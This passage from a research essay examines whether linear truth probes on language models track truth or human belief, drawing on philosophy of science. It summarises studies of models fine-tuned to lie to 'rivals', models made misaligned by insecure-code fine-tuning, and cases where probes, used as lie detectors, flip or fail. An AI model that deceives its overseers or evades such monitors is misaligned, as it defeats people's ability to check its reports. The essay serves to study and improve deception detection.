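Yang and Park then tried to transfer the ability from a good network to a poor one. Training the poor network to copy the good one's outputs raised their agreement on the next token from 81% to about 83% or 84%, but accuracy on mixed groups stayed near its minimum. Training it to copy the good network's activations raised that accuracy to about 0.28. Yang and Park reproduced the benefit of copying activations in Pythia language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Evidently, two networks can agree on most outputs while their activations support very different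 generalizations. This is mildly encouraging for anyone using probes, because probes read activations. But the probe in this experiment was useful for predicting an outcome that Yang and Park could measure.

Few people can afford to pretrain a very large model dozens of times, so the evidence at that scale comes mostly from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misaligned more broadly, using two seeds for each of several open models with up to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, became clearly more misaligned with both seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was highly significant with one seed and just short of significance with the other. This is weak evidence that the seed matters, because two runs can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing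 much. The figures also do not show that the two runs matched on any other measure.

Copies of a model are probably more alike on ordinary inputs when the model is larger and its data more varied. But the speech results show that copies of a model with billions of parameters can still differ greatly on unfamiliar inputs.

### When the wrong predictor scores best

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. In such a conflict, the predictor that scores best is the wrong one to deploy. They discuss classifiers that diagnose skin lesions from photographs. Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with surgical ink before someone photographs it, so the ink in the picture reflects a doctor's judgment.

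If the ink helps predict the diagnosis beyond what is visible in the lesion, a classifier that relies on ink will beat one that ignores it on held-out photographs from the same clinics. Retraining with new seeds will tend to produce more classifiers that rely on ink, and choosing the one with the highest score will select one of these. The remedy is to change the data, for instance by cropping out the ink, and to accept a lower score on the original photographs. If the lesion alone supports equally good predictions, classifiers with and without the shortcut will score equally well. An extra requirement, such as giving the same diagnosis when the ink is digitally removed, can then rule out the shortcut without lowering accuracy.

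("Structural" means something else in Parikh's taxonomy, where it describes ties that more data of the same type can't break. In D'Amour and colleagues' structural conflict there is no tie.)

A truth probe may tie with a probe for human belief, or it may lose to one because the labels contain mistakes that informed people share, much as a classifier that ignores ink loses to one that reproduces a doctor's judgment. It is worth checking which case applies before looking for a tie-breaker, because a tie-breaker applied only to the top scorers would exclude a truth probe that came second.

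Retraining helps somewhat with this, since the copies often vary when there is a tie and tend to fail in the same way when there is a conflict. But uniform failure can have other causes. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers," which the models took to imply that the senators helped the managers. The models all started from the same pretrained weights, which could have led them to the same error even if a better solution would have scored equally well on the standard set. Uniform success is not a reliable guide to what a model represents either. Representations can be consistent across runs without aligning with an unobserved ground truth, and Nelson, Fumero and colleagues define the two properties separately in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*.

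### Applying the lesson to probes

Two predictors, or two truth probes, can have equal scores and still work differently. Explanations of data in general have the same problem. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships in the data, so successful prediction is not enough to show that anyone has found the right mechanism.

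The seed test needs adapting because a standard linear probe has a single best solution, so retraining it with a new seed gives the same probe. The genetic risk scores are a better example to follow. One can retrain the probe on different samples of checkable statements, vary the layer and the strength of the penalty, and keep only the probes whose held-out scores are equally good. If these probes classify hard statements very differently, some arbitrary choice is determining how a probe classifies statements about the backdoor.

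These studies could tell good behaviour from bad because the researchers knew the correct answers, even for data unfamiliar to the models. Pixelating a photograph of a heron doesn't change its correct label. McCoy and colleagues wrote their sentences from templates whose grammar determined the answer, Ginjala and colleagues had transcripts of the recordings, and Yang and Park could calculate every angle from the true coordinates. This method doesn't carry over to truth probes on statements that nobody can check, because a shifted test without known answers could not show which probe is right.

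Contrastive tests depend less on labels. A researcher can test whether a model changes its output when "man" becomes "woman" without knowing the correct output, as long as it should be the same in both cases. The equivalent for truth probes would be a change to the input that should alter what people believe without altering what is true.

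## Rival scientific theories that fit the same observations

Scientists have often had two theories that fitted every available observation, with no independent way to check which was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with a shopping example. If all we know is that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we can rule out six oranges, but we can't tell whether they bought one, two or three.

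The entry distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination. *Holist* underdetermination arises when a prediction fails, because every prediction rests on several assumptions and the failure doesn't show which to give up. *Contrastive* underdetermination arises when more than one theory fits the evidence, so the evidence doesn't settle which to believe. Either problem may be transient, lasting only until better evidence turns up, or permanent, meaning no possible evidence would resolve it. The puzzle about the fruit is transient, because a look in the bag would solve it.

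When two probes are tied, it makes sense to look for new evidence if the tie is transient, but if it is permanent, the choice has to rest on something other than evidence.

### Foucault's experiment on light

In the early nineteenth century, physicists had two theories of light. According to the emission theory, which went back to Newton, light is a stream of tiny, fast projectiles that matter attracts and repels. According to the wave theory, which went back to Huygens, it is a vibration travelling through a medium called the ether. Both explained why light bends when it enters water, but they implied different speeds. If n is the refractive index of water relative to air, which anyone can work out from the angle of bending, then:

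emission theory: speed in water = n × speed in air (about 1.33 times as fast)

wave theory: speed in water = speed in air / n (about 0.75 times as fast)

François Arago proposed a way to compare the speed of light in air and in water, but nobody could make it work until Léon Foucault modified it in 1850. Foucault's apparatus used a turning mirror to form two spots of light, a colourless one from light that had passed through air and a greenish one from light that had passed through water. If light were faster in water, the greenish spot would appear to the left of the other. It appeared to the right, and Foucault declared the emission theory incompatible with the facts.

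The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, denied that any experiment could be so decisive. The idea that light consists of projectiles predicted a higher speed in water only when combined with assumptions about the forces that water exerts on them, among other things. Foucault's result showed that the projectile idea or at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but not which. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with the experiment if they had wanted to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to infer the fault from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine every wheel.

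When a prediction fails, it can be hard to tell whether the theory or some other assumption is wrong. This is the holist problem. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they again looked for an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly lacked a good explanation until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

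Duhem also raised the contrastive problem. Even if the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles were certainly false, that would prove the wave theory only if no third theory were possible, and Maxwell supplied one by treating light as an electrical disturbance.

Philosophers and historians still disagree about this episode. Morizot (2023), in *Historical synthesis supporting Duhem's demonstration of the impossibility of the `experimentum crucis'*, sides with Duhem. Cassini (2015) defends crucial experiments, arguing that physicists can describe their results in terms that presuppose neither theory. On this view, a result can support one theory and count against its rival without being enough to accept or reject either. That would be enough for many people choosing a probe, since evidence that moves the odds from 1:1 to 20:1 is valuable even without proof.

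The holist problem also affects probes. Even if a probe tracks truth, researchers can't predict its score for "Bissau is in Congo" without also assuming that the model has the fact right and that they are reading a suitable layer. If the score looks wrong, the probe may not track truth, either assumption may be false, or the statement may be mislabelled. The fault is easier to investigate here because anyone with the model's weights can examine its parts. They can also recheck the label or test the same fact in different words.

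The holist problem begins with a failed prediction, but a probe for truth and a probe for informed belief can tie without one. Their tie is a case of contrastive underdetermination, because both probes can be right about every statement we can check.

A contrastive tie, in which rival theories fit the evidence equally well, is a narrower problem than the word "underdetermination" sometimes suggests. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan distinguishes the claim that a theory has at least one equally well supported rival from the much stronger claim that all its rivals are equally well supported, and complains that people infer the second from the first. Labels are still evidence against a probe for popular superstition, so a tie among the best-fitting probes does not justify using any probe one likes.

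### A universe at rest or in motion

The standard example of permanent underdetermination comes from Bas van Fraassen, who discussed absolute and relative motion in Newton's physics in *To Save the Phenomena* (1976). Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest. Suppose instead that everything in it also drifts at a constant velocity v. The position xᵢ of each body at time t then becomes:

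xᵢ(t) + v · t

If every body in a Newtonian universe is given the same extra constant velocity v, all their positions shift by v · t, so the distance between any two bodies stays the same. Accelerations stay the same too, since a constant velocity adds none. Newton's law of gravitation depends only on distances and masses, and his second law relates forces to accelerations. If the original motions obey these laws, so do the shifted ones, and nobody inside the universe can detect the drift. Each value of v therefore gives a different theory of how fast the universe is drifting, and all these theories predict the same observations.

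It is less clear how much such examples prove. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, considers pairs of theories that can be proved equivalent within a journal article. Such a proof needs a manageable description of all of each theory's observable consequences, and in practice this description has to use the theory's own concepts. A short proof therefore usually translates the concepts of one theory into those of the other.

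Sometimes the translation is complete, as with the matrix and wave versions of quantum mechanics from the 1920s, which are probably one theory in different notation. In other cases, one theory includes something that the other lacks. Lorentz and Einstein agreed about how much moving clocks slow down and moving rods shrink, but Lorentz's theory also included an ether with a definite state of rest, which no measurement could identify. Since Einstein's theory accounted for the same observations without it, most physicists decided that the state of rest was not physically real. They treat Newton's absolute rest the same way, which reduces van Fraassen's infinitely many theories to one.

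Norton concludes only that nobody can rule out that such pairs are variants of one theory, and Lorentz kept insisting that his theory was different. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* goes further, arguing that theories with all the same observational consequences must also agree on many theoretical claims, and that a structural realist, who holds that science gets the structure of the world right, has no grounds for choosing between them.

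Some probes are variants of each other. If someone reverses the sign of every weight and of the constant, and then reads a low score as "true", the result is the same probe. Truth and informed belief are not variants in this sense, because they differ outside C, the set of checkable statements. If the program has a backdoor, an intruder can use it, whatever the reviewers believe. The proof that the two properties agree on C is short, since informed people who can check a statement will believe the right answer. But Norton's argument about short proofs applies to theories that agree on all possible observations, and this proof covers only C.

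Each property helps a language model predict some kinds of text, so dropping either one would make its predictions worse. Physicists, by contrast, could drop absolute rest without losing any predictive accuracy.

### Missing predictions and missing verdicts

Tied probes therefore differ in a basic way from empirically equivalent theories. The theories about the Newtonian universes agree on every observation, but anyone can run both probes on the statement about the backdoor and see one give "true" and the other "false". There is no trusted verdict on which answer is right.

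The two theories of light before Foucault's experiment are a better precedent. They predicted different speeds for light in water, but nobody could yet measure that speed.

| | Newtonian universes | Theories of light before 1850 | Truth and human-belief probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the candidates disagree about anything people could observe or find out? | No | Yes, the speed of light in water | Yes, many hard statements |
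| What is missing? | A prediction on which they differ | A working instrument | A trusted verdict |
| What could break the tie? | Nothing within Newton's mechanics | Foucault's apparatus | Reliable answers to some of the hard statements |

A person also loses more by not choosing between probes than by not choosing between theories. Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at theories whose claims about observable things are all true. Someone who accepts this can ignore the velocity of the universe, because every value leads to the same predictions. A probe's user could likewise ask only for correct answers to checkable questions, and both probes would meet that standard. But they would still give conflicting answers about whether the drug is safe, which is the question the user needed a probe to answer.

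Choosing between the probes is harder in one way than Foucault's case, where both sides could accept the position of a greenish spot as evidence without first agreeing on what light is. If researchers ask a panel of experts to label the hard statements, the human-belief probe will win by construction, because it tracks what well-informed people believe. A fair test needs a source of answers that does not just repeat those beliefs.

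### Goodman's grue

One of the best-known puzzles about induction also involves hypotheses that agree on past cases but disagree openly about new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to pose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the definition, in which t is some future time:

x is grue if someone examines x before t and it is green, or if nobody examines x before t and it is blue.

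All emeralds examined so far are green, so they are also grue. If instances support a generalisation, these emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But the grue generalisation implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue. Almost everyone expects them to be green, but it is surprisingly hard to justify that expectation.

It is easy to build a similar predicate for statements. With T for truth and B for informed belief, as before, the predicate "true if checkable, otherwise believed by informed people" is:

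G(x) = T(x) if x is in C, and B(x) otherwise

Because T and B are equal on C, G is the same property as B. Its definition looks as contrived as grue's because it switches from one property to another at the limit of what people can check, much as grue switches at t. But the switch is only in the wording, and the plain phrase "believed by informed people" describes the same property without it. Likewise, "believed by informed people if checkable, otherwise true" is a roundabout description of truth.

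Goodman used a similar symmetry against critics who objected that the definition of grue mentions a time. "Bleen" is the reverse of grue and means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so which words need a time in their definitions depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Mentioning a time also does not disqualify a concept. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cosmologists can make good use of the concept of happening within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

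Goodman answered that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. This helps little in choosing among probes, because belief is a well-entrenched concept too. Pollsters, teachers and advertisers constantly make predictions from what people believe. Truth may be even better entrenched, but entrenchment reflects human habits, so it is only weak evidence about which quantity a network's training has made prominent.

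Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, argues that the symmetry between green and grue holds only in artificial settings that leave out or rewrite everything else people know. In ordinary settings, other facts break the symmetry. Emeralds, for example, get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, which do not depend on when anyone looks at the stone.

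The same kind of reasoning does not count against a human-belief feature. The facts outside the labels make such a feature more plausible, because language models learn from text whose authors mostly write what they believe. The feature also differs from the all-purpose rivals that some philosophers construct. André Kukla, for instance, pairs any theory with the hypothesis that the world obeys it only when someone is observing. Kyle Stanford replies that this casts no more doubt on science than on any other belief. Philip Kitcher asks critics to produce a specific rival before expecting anyone to give up a theory. A human-belief feature would meet that demand if the model really computes it and it yields its own answer about the drug.

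Grue-style suspicion is still useful against a different rival, a probe that tracks truth on checkable statements and people's *offhand* opinion on all others. Labels can rule out a probe that tracks offhand opinion throughout, but not this one. This predicate really switches from truth to another standard, because offhand opinion is often wrong or absent within C. To compute it, a model would need to represent whether people can check each statement and change its answer accordingly. Doing so has no obvious benefit for predicting ordinary text, so we can reasonably give this rival low odds. The odds should be higher for a model trained to please human raters, who may reward true answers when they can check them and otherwise go by their impressions.

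### When more becomes checkable

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin challenged the idea that equivalent theories must stay equivalent in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). Their first argument has three premises, none of them very controversial:

- What scientists can observe changes as they develop new instruments and methods.
- A theory yields predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, such as how a telescope works.
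- Scientists revise these assumptions as they learn more.

Two theories may therefore have the same observable consequences today and different ones later. Any judgment that they are equivalent is relative to the science of its time, and anyone who thinks a particular pair will stay equivalent has to argue for it.

The Newtonian universes show how this might happen. If light travels at a fixed speed through an ether at absolute rest, its speed as measured on Earth should depend on the Earth's velocity through the ether. The theory that the universe is at rest and the theory that it is drifting then predict different measurements. Physicists looked for this effect, did not find it, and eventually gave up the assumption of an ether at absolute rest. Until then, accepted physics provided a way to tell the theories apart.

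Scientists have sometimes found observations that distinguish theories that had seemed to fit the same evidence. Classical thermodynamics treats heat without reference to molecules, while the kinetic theory explains it by their motion. The kinetic theory allows a kettle to freeze on a hot stove, but this is so improbable that nobody will ever see it. Norton points out that it became feasible to distinguish the two theories by observation once people stopped looking at hopeless cases like kettles. One observation that did so was the random jittering of microscopic grains in water.

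For probes, the set of checkable statements plays the part of the observable, and it grows. So does informed belief. If Cₜ is the set of statements that people can check at time t, and Bₜ is what informed people believe at that time, then:

T(x) = Bₜ(x) for every x in Cₜ

By 2056, thirty years of use will have shown that the drug in the table is harmful, and informed people will believe it is. But a human-belief probe fitted to a model from 2026 tracks the belief of 2026, so its verdict that the drug is harmless will turn out to be wrong. The 2056 label can therefore help to separate the two old probes, as long as someone kept the model or wrote down the probes' verdicts.

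Philosophers who take underdetermination more seriously have two replies to Laudan and Leplin, and both apply here. One is that equivalence should be judged between total systems, meaning theories together with all their auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a researcher has only one probe and is considering two explanations of its scores:

- The probe tracks what the model takes to be true, and the model shares every mistake of informed people.
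- The probe tracks what informed people believe.

These explanations predict the same score on every statement, whether or not we can check it. The news about the drug in 2056 would not show which explanation is right, since both imply that the probe would be wrong about the drug. Only other evidence of what the model represents could show this, such as signs elsewhere in its behaviour that it had information about the harm. The probe's verdicts are equally accurate under both explanations, but under the second, the model might also contain a truth feature that the probe has missed, so it would be worth looking for another direction.

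The other reply is that a theory's rival can be different each time. If some rival always fits the evidence, a person deciding what to believe always faces a tie, even if no single tie lasts. The philosopher Larry Sklar called a tie that depends on current evidence "transient" underdetermination, and Kyle Stanford argues that it threatens belief in scientific theories if it keeps recurring. The formula above shows why such ties would recur for probes. A label from 2056 can count against a feature that tracks the beliefs of 2026, but not against one that tracks the beliefs of 2056. Researchers who train a new model in 2056 will face the same kind of tie, with a larger set of checkable statements and a new set of hard ones.

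### A tie with a deadline

The tie between a truth probe and a human-belief probe is therefore contrastive, and for many hard statements it is transient but recurrent. The earlier result that labels from C can't break the tie covers only one kind of data at one time. Norton sets aside cases where evidence is just very hard to get, because they don't support the thesis that evidence must always fail to settle which theory is right. The backdoor is such a case, since someone could write a better analysis tool next month, or an attacker could reveal the backdoor by using it.

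Other statements may never become checkable, such as a claim about what two people said in an unrecorded conversation before they died. Similarly, general relativity permits universes that differ in overall shape, but even an observer who lived forever could never receive evidence showing which one is ours. John Earman uses such universes to argue that permanent underdetermination is a real problem in science.

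Labels for other hard statements could show which probe is better, so choosing one does not require knowing whether statements like these are true. Applying the result to the conversation would still mean assuming that the probe tracks the same property there, and no label could test that assumption.

Most decisions can't wait for the evidence that would break a tie between candidate probes. Doctors deciding whether to prescribe a drug in 2026 can't use a label that arrives in 2056. For their decision the tie is effectively permanent, and a high score on questions that can be checked today does not make it safe to act as though the tie were broken. It would be a mistake for probe developers to treat the tie as permanent, because that would discourage them from looking for evidence that may well exist. They can save each candidate's dated verdicts on hard statements and prioritize statements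 whose answers will arrive soon. The model will probably be out of date by the time enough answers have come in, so researchers will then have to judge whether a method that found the truth feature in the old model is likely to find it in the new one.

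## Designing tests on which the candidate probes disagree

More labels of the usual kind can't separate two properties that agree on every labelled item. A test can separate them if it uses items on which they disagree and someone can find out the right answers, as Foucault's apparatus did for the two theories of light. For probes, this takes four steps:

1. Name the rivals, meaning every property that would have produced the same training labels. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) mentions two that critics of truth probes had raised: how commonly people hold a belief, and what a person named in the text would think of it.
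2. Find or build inputs on which the rivals give different verdicts.
3. Get the right answers from a source that doesn't depend on any of the rivals. If one rival is expert opinion, a panel of experts won't do.
4. Freeze the probes' weights, score them on these inputs, and compare the scores with what each rival predicts.

### The word "not"

A probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", could be tracking the truth of the whole statement or the truth of its core claim, which is the statement without any "not". The two always match in affirmative statements, but "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" is false while its core claim is true.

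Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions in the activations. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If μ is the average for the topic, the activations are roughly:

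a = μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here t_G is a general truth direction. The product τ · p is +1 exactly when the core claim is true, so t_P is a direction for the core claim. Among affirmative statements, the average true statement differs from the average false one by 2(t_G + t_P), and a probe that points along this difference blends the two directions. Among negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). The blended probe therefore separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to:

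(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The blend of truth and human belief in the earlier example had the same difference of squares. If t_P is the stronger direction, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones.

Adding negated statements to the training data solves the problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes one truth direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones, then adds them so that t_P cancels. *Social Priors* used Bürger and colleagues' method to fit its frozen direction to facts about cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both. That direction reached an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and among negated ones.

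This tie involved two distinct features, since *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found perpendicular directions in Llama 2 for a statement's truth and for the truth of its core claim. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was about 94% accurate at telling simple true statements from false ones. Its accuracy on more realistic lies is 82% in one version of the work and 94% or 95% in others. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger agreed that t_G might still be a combination of other features, because nobody can test every distribution shift.

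### A secret for allies only

Jayabahu designed a game in which a model should answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
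| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model replies with one of two letters, and the prompt sets their meanings separately for each trial. If the meanings were fixed, a probe for the answer could be detecting which letter the model was about to produce.

Ally trials yield the same probe whether its label is the secret bit or the prescribed answer, and rival trials show which of the two its scores track. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose secret bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one whose secret bit is 0. The AUROC for truth is then:

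AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

On rival trials the prescribed answer is 1 when the secret bit is 0, so the two groups swap places:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Either one score is higher than the other or they tie, so the two AUROCs sum to 1. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any probe on any model.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for answering allies truthfully and rivals falsely, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on held-out rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The prescribed answer on those trials was the false one, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994.

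A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. A linear probe could therefore still read the secret, so the 0.006 score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the mixed probe's direction and the ally probe's was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the mixed probe was not just the ally probe with its sign reversed.

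In one Llama-3.1-8B model that lied to every rival, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 for truth. Another version, trained with a different step size and batch size, gave all rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and its ally-fitted probe scored 0.815. In both cases, the training labels matched truth and the prescribed answer equally well, and the difference appeared only on the rival trials.

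The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally-fitted probe (700 rather than about 350), and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result shows that the bit is recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of it. To check this, Jayabahu made another version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. In this version, however, no model both lied to rivals and answered allies reliably, so Jayabahu couldn't reproduce the main result.

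The third limit matters most for truth and human belief. Fitting the mixed probe requires rival trials with correct labels. Jayabahu had those labels because the experiment set the bit. For a human-belief probe, the equivalent of a rival trial is a statement like the one about the backdoor, and nobody has labels for such statements.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often fit a new probe for every prompt or version of a model and compare the scores. A difference in scores could come from the activations or from the new probe. To separate these causes, Jayabahu gave 15 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals to Llama-3.1-8B. A probe fitted on ally trials under one wording, then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 for truth on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000.

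Under one of the wordings, the frozen and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080. Validation on ally trials therefore did not reveal that the refitted probe would reverse on rival trials.

Frozen probes can score much lower than refitted ones. When Jayabahu took mixed probes from the game with a stated bit and applied them to the game with an inferred bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model, although refitted probes reached 1.000. The refitted score shows only whether some direction works in the new game. Anyone choosing a probe for future use needs the frozen score, which shows whether the old direction still works.

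Even a frozen probe's output can change for reasons that are hard to interpret. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the output of a probe frozen after the first turn of a conversation changed with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept after the user's next message. The model may have changed what it represented as true, or the probe may have been tracking the answer the model was going to give.

### Alice and Bob

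In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a similar test for a wider range of questions. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors if it contains Bob. For example, Alice accepts 22 + 59 = 81, but Bob accepts 22 + 59 = 91, because his rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. In a dataset about regional capitals, Bob thinks the capital is always the region's largest city.

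A probe trained on Alice's prompts could track either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. Mallen and colleagues tested such probes on Bob's prompts, using examples on which Alice and Bob disagree. A probe that tracks correctness should score near 1 on these examples, and one that tracks the output should score near 0.

In the middle layers, most probes tracked correctness, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead, much as Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes often read the true bit in middle layers and its opposite near the end. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which a probe comes close to its best performance on data like its training data. The rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, though they adopted it partly because middle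 layers did better in their own results.

A harder version of the test is more like choosing a truth probe. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. This share varied widely across datasets: it was 92% on a question about hemispheres but only 40% on school science questions.

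This is encouraging, because the probes didn't just reproduce the errors of a character whose views the model had learned. But fine-tuning had taught these models the correct answers to Alice's questions, including hard ones, and nobody can do the same for questions about the backdoor or the drug. Bob's errors also follow crude rules, whereas an informed person's view of a program is complicated and usually right.

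### Testing several rivals separately

A probe that passes one test may fail another. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets, each of which sets truth against a different property:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt includes wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so a false answer becomes the more likely continuation.
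- *A character's belief.* The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The false answer uses them and the true answer doesn't.

Eight probes from earlier work each failed at least one of the three tests on these datasets. A new probe trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three.

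Their larger dataset shows how a test can introduce another explanation for a probe's high score. It contains 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and others as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. All the true answers follow the assistant's prompt and all the false ones follow a character's prompt, so a probe that detected only the prompt would get a perfect score. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed true and false answers after the same character's prompt. Many of the earlier probes failed this second test, including some that had probably learned to recognise prompts because their training data had the same flaw.

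### Answers that a model misjudges

A probe may also track a model's judgement of its own answer instead of truth. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and film actors, then asked each model to judge whether its answer was correct. Lu kept only confident judgements and read the activations at the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

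| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Groups B and C help to separate correctness from self-judgement, because a probe for correctness should rank B above C and a probe for self-judgement should rank C above B. Correctness and self-judgement agree in groups A and D, so those groups don't help.

Suppose the activations contain a correctness direction of strength a and a self-judgement direction of strength b. For a probe that points from the average of D to the average of A, Lu derives this difference between the mean scores of C and B:

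4(b² − a²)

The same difference of squares applies here. If self-judgement is a stronger feature than correctness, a probe trained only on data where the two agree will score wrong answers that the model endorses above correct answers that it rejects.

A simple probe fitted only to the labels "correct" and "wrong" tended to rank C above B. Lu trained it on one subject and tested it on the other, then swapped the subjects, for each of the four models. In these eight comparisons, the probability that it ranked C above B was between 0.567 and 0.874. Lu then used all four groups to estimate separate directions for self-judgement and correctness. On the new subject, the self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement with an AUROC between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.167 and 0.441, so it too tended to follow the model's opinion. Adjusting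 for the likelihood and length of the answers did not remove the asymmetry. Good performance on a new subject was therefore better evidence of self-judgement than of a real truth feature.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the probe is for. If a model confidently endorses a wrong answer, it may have no information that a probe could use to detect the error. Groups B and C contain only cases the model itself misjudged, so they are hard for any probe. However, Lu notes that self-judgement may reflect how familiar or fluent an answer seems, rather than the model's best evidence.

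A good test item needs separate evidence that the model has the relevant information. For example, if the model can write a working attack through a program's backdoor, that would be evidence that it has information about the backdoor. A probe that then classified the program as clean would be failing to detect information the model could use.

### The people who know less than the testers

In all these tests, the researchers knew the right answers because they had set the secret bit, looked up the capital or checked the sum. A trusted label is therefore also something that informed people, in this case the researchers, believe.

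Let D be the set of test items, and let E(x) be what the testers believe about item x once they have the labels. If the labels are right, then:

T(x) = E(x) for every x in D

By the earlier argument from Bayes' rule, the test can't change the odds between a probe for truth and a probe for the testers' beliefs. It can count against a probe for another group's beliefs only through items that the testers get right and that group gets wrong.

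Bob and the flat-earther are such people, and so are the historical figures in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) collects questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, and uses a standard of truth similar to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. A good score is evidence that a probe doesn't track popular belief, but a probe that tracks what Wikipedia's editors believe would also score well.

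Tests against less informed people are still worth running, because they can expose a probe that tracks common opinion. For a stronger test, the testers need to know something unknown to the people whose beliefs the probe might track. They could withhold knowledge from those people, wait until they themselves learn more, or use a computer to settle a question that nobody had been able to answer.

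### Hiding answers from the labellers

Mallen and colleagues describe sandwiching, a method from research on supervising capable AI systems. People who know less than the model supply the labels, and experts who know more than the model supply the correct answers for the evaluation.

For example, people with no training in chemistry could label the chemistry statements they can check, and researchers could fit probes to those labels. Chemists would then pick statements that the labellers get wrong. A truth probe should classify these correctly, while a probe for the labellers' beliefs should reproduce their mistakes. A probe study with human labellers remains a proposal, though Mallen and colleagues ran a similar test on hard questions. Instead of using human labellers, they defined difficulty by measures such as the size of the numbers in a sum or a city's population.

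Success would show that a probe does more than reproduce its labellers' beliefs. But the model was also trained on chemists' writing, so the probe might be tracking chemists' beliefs instead of novices'. Repeating the test with better labellers doesn't solve this, because the training data still includes text by people who know more than they do. When the labellers are the best experts alive, there is no such text, and a probe that had relied on it would stop improving exactly where people need it. Removing the experts' writing from the training data would make the test fairer, but it would be expensive, and the model might then not learn the answers.

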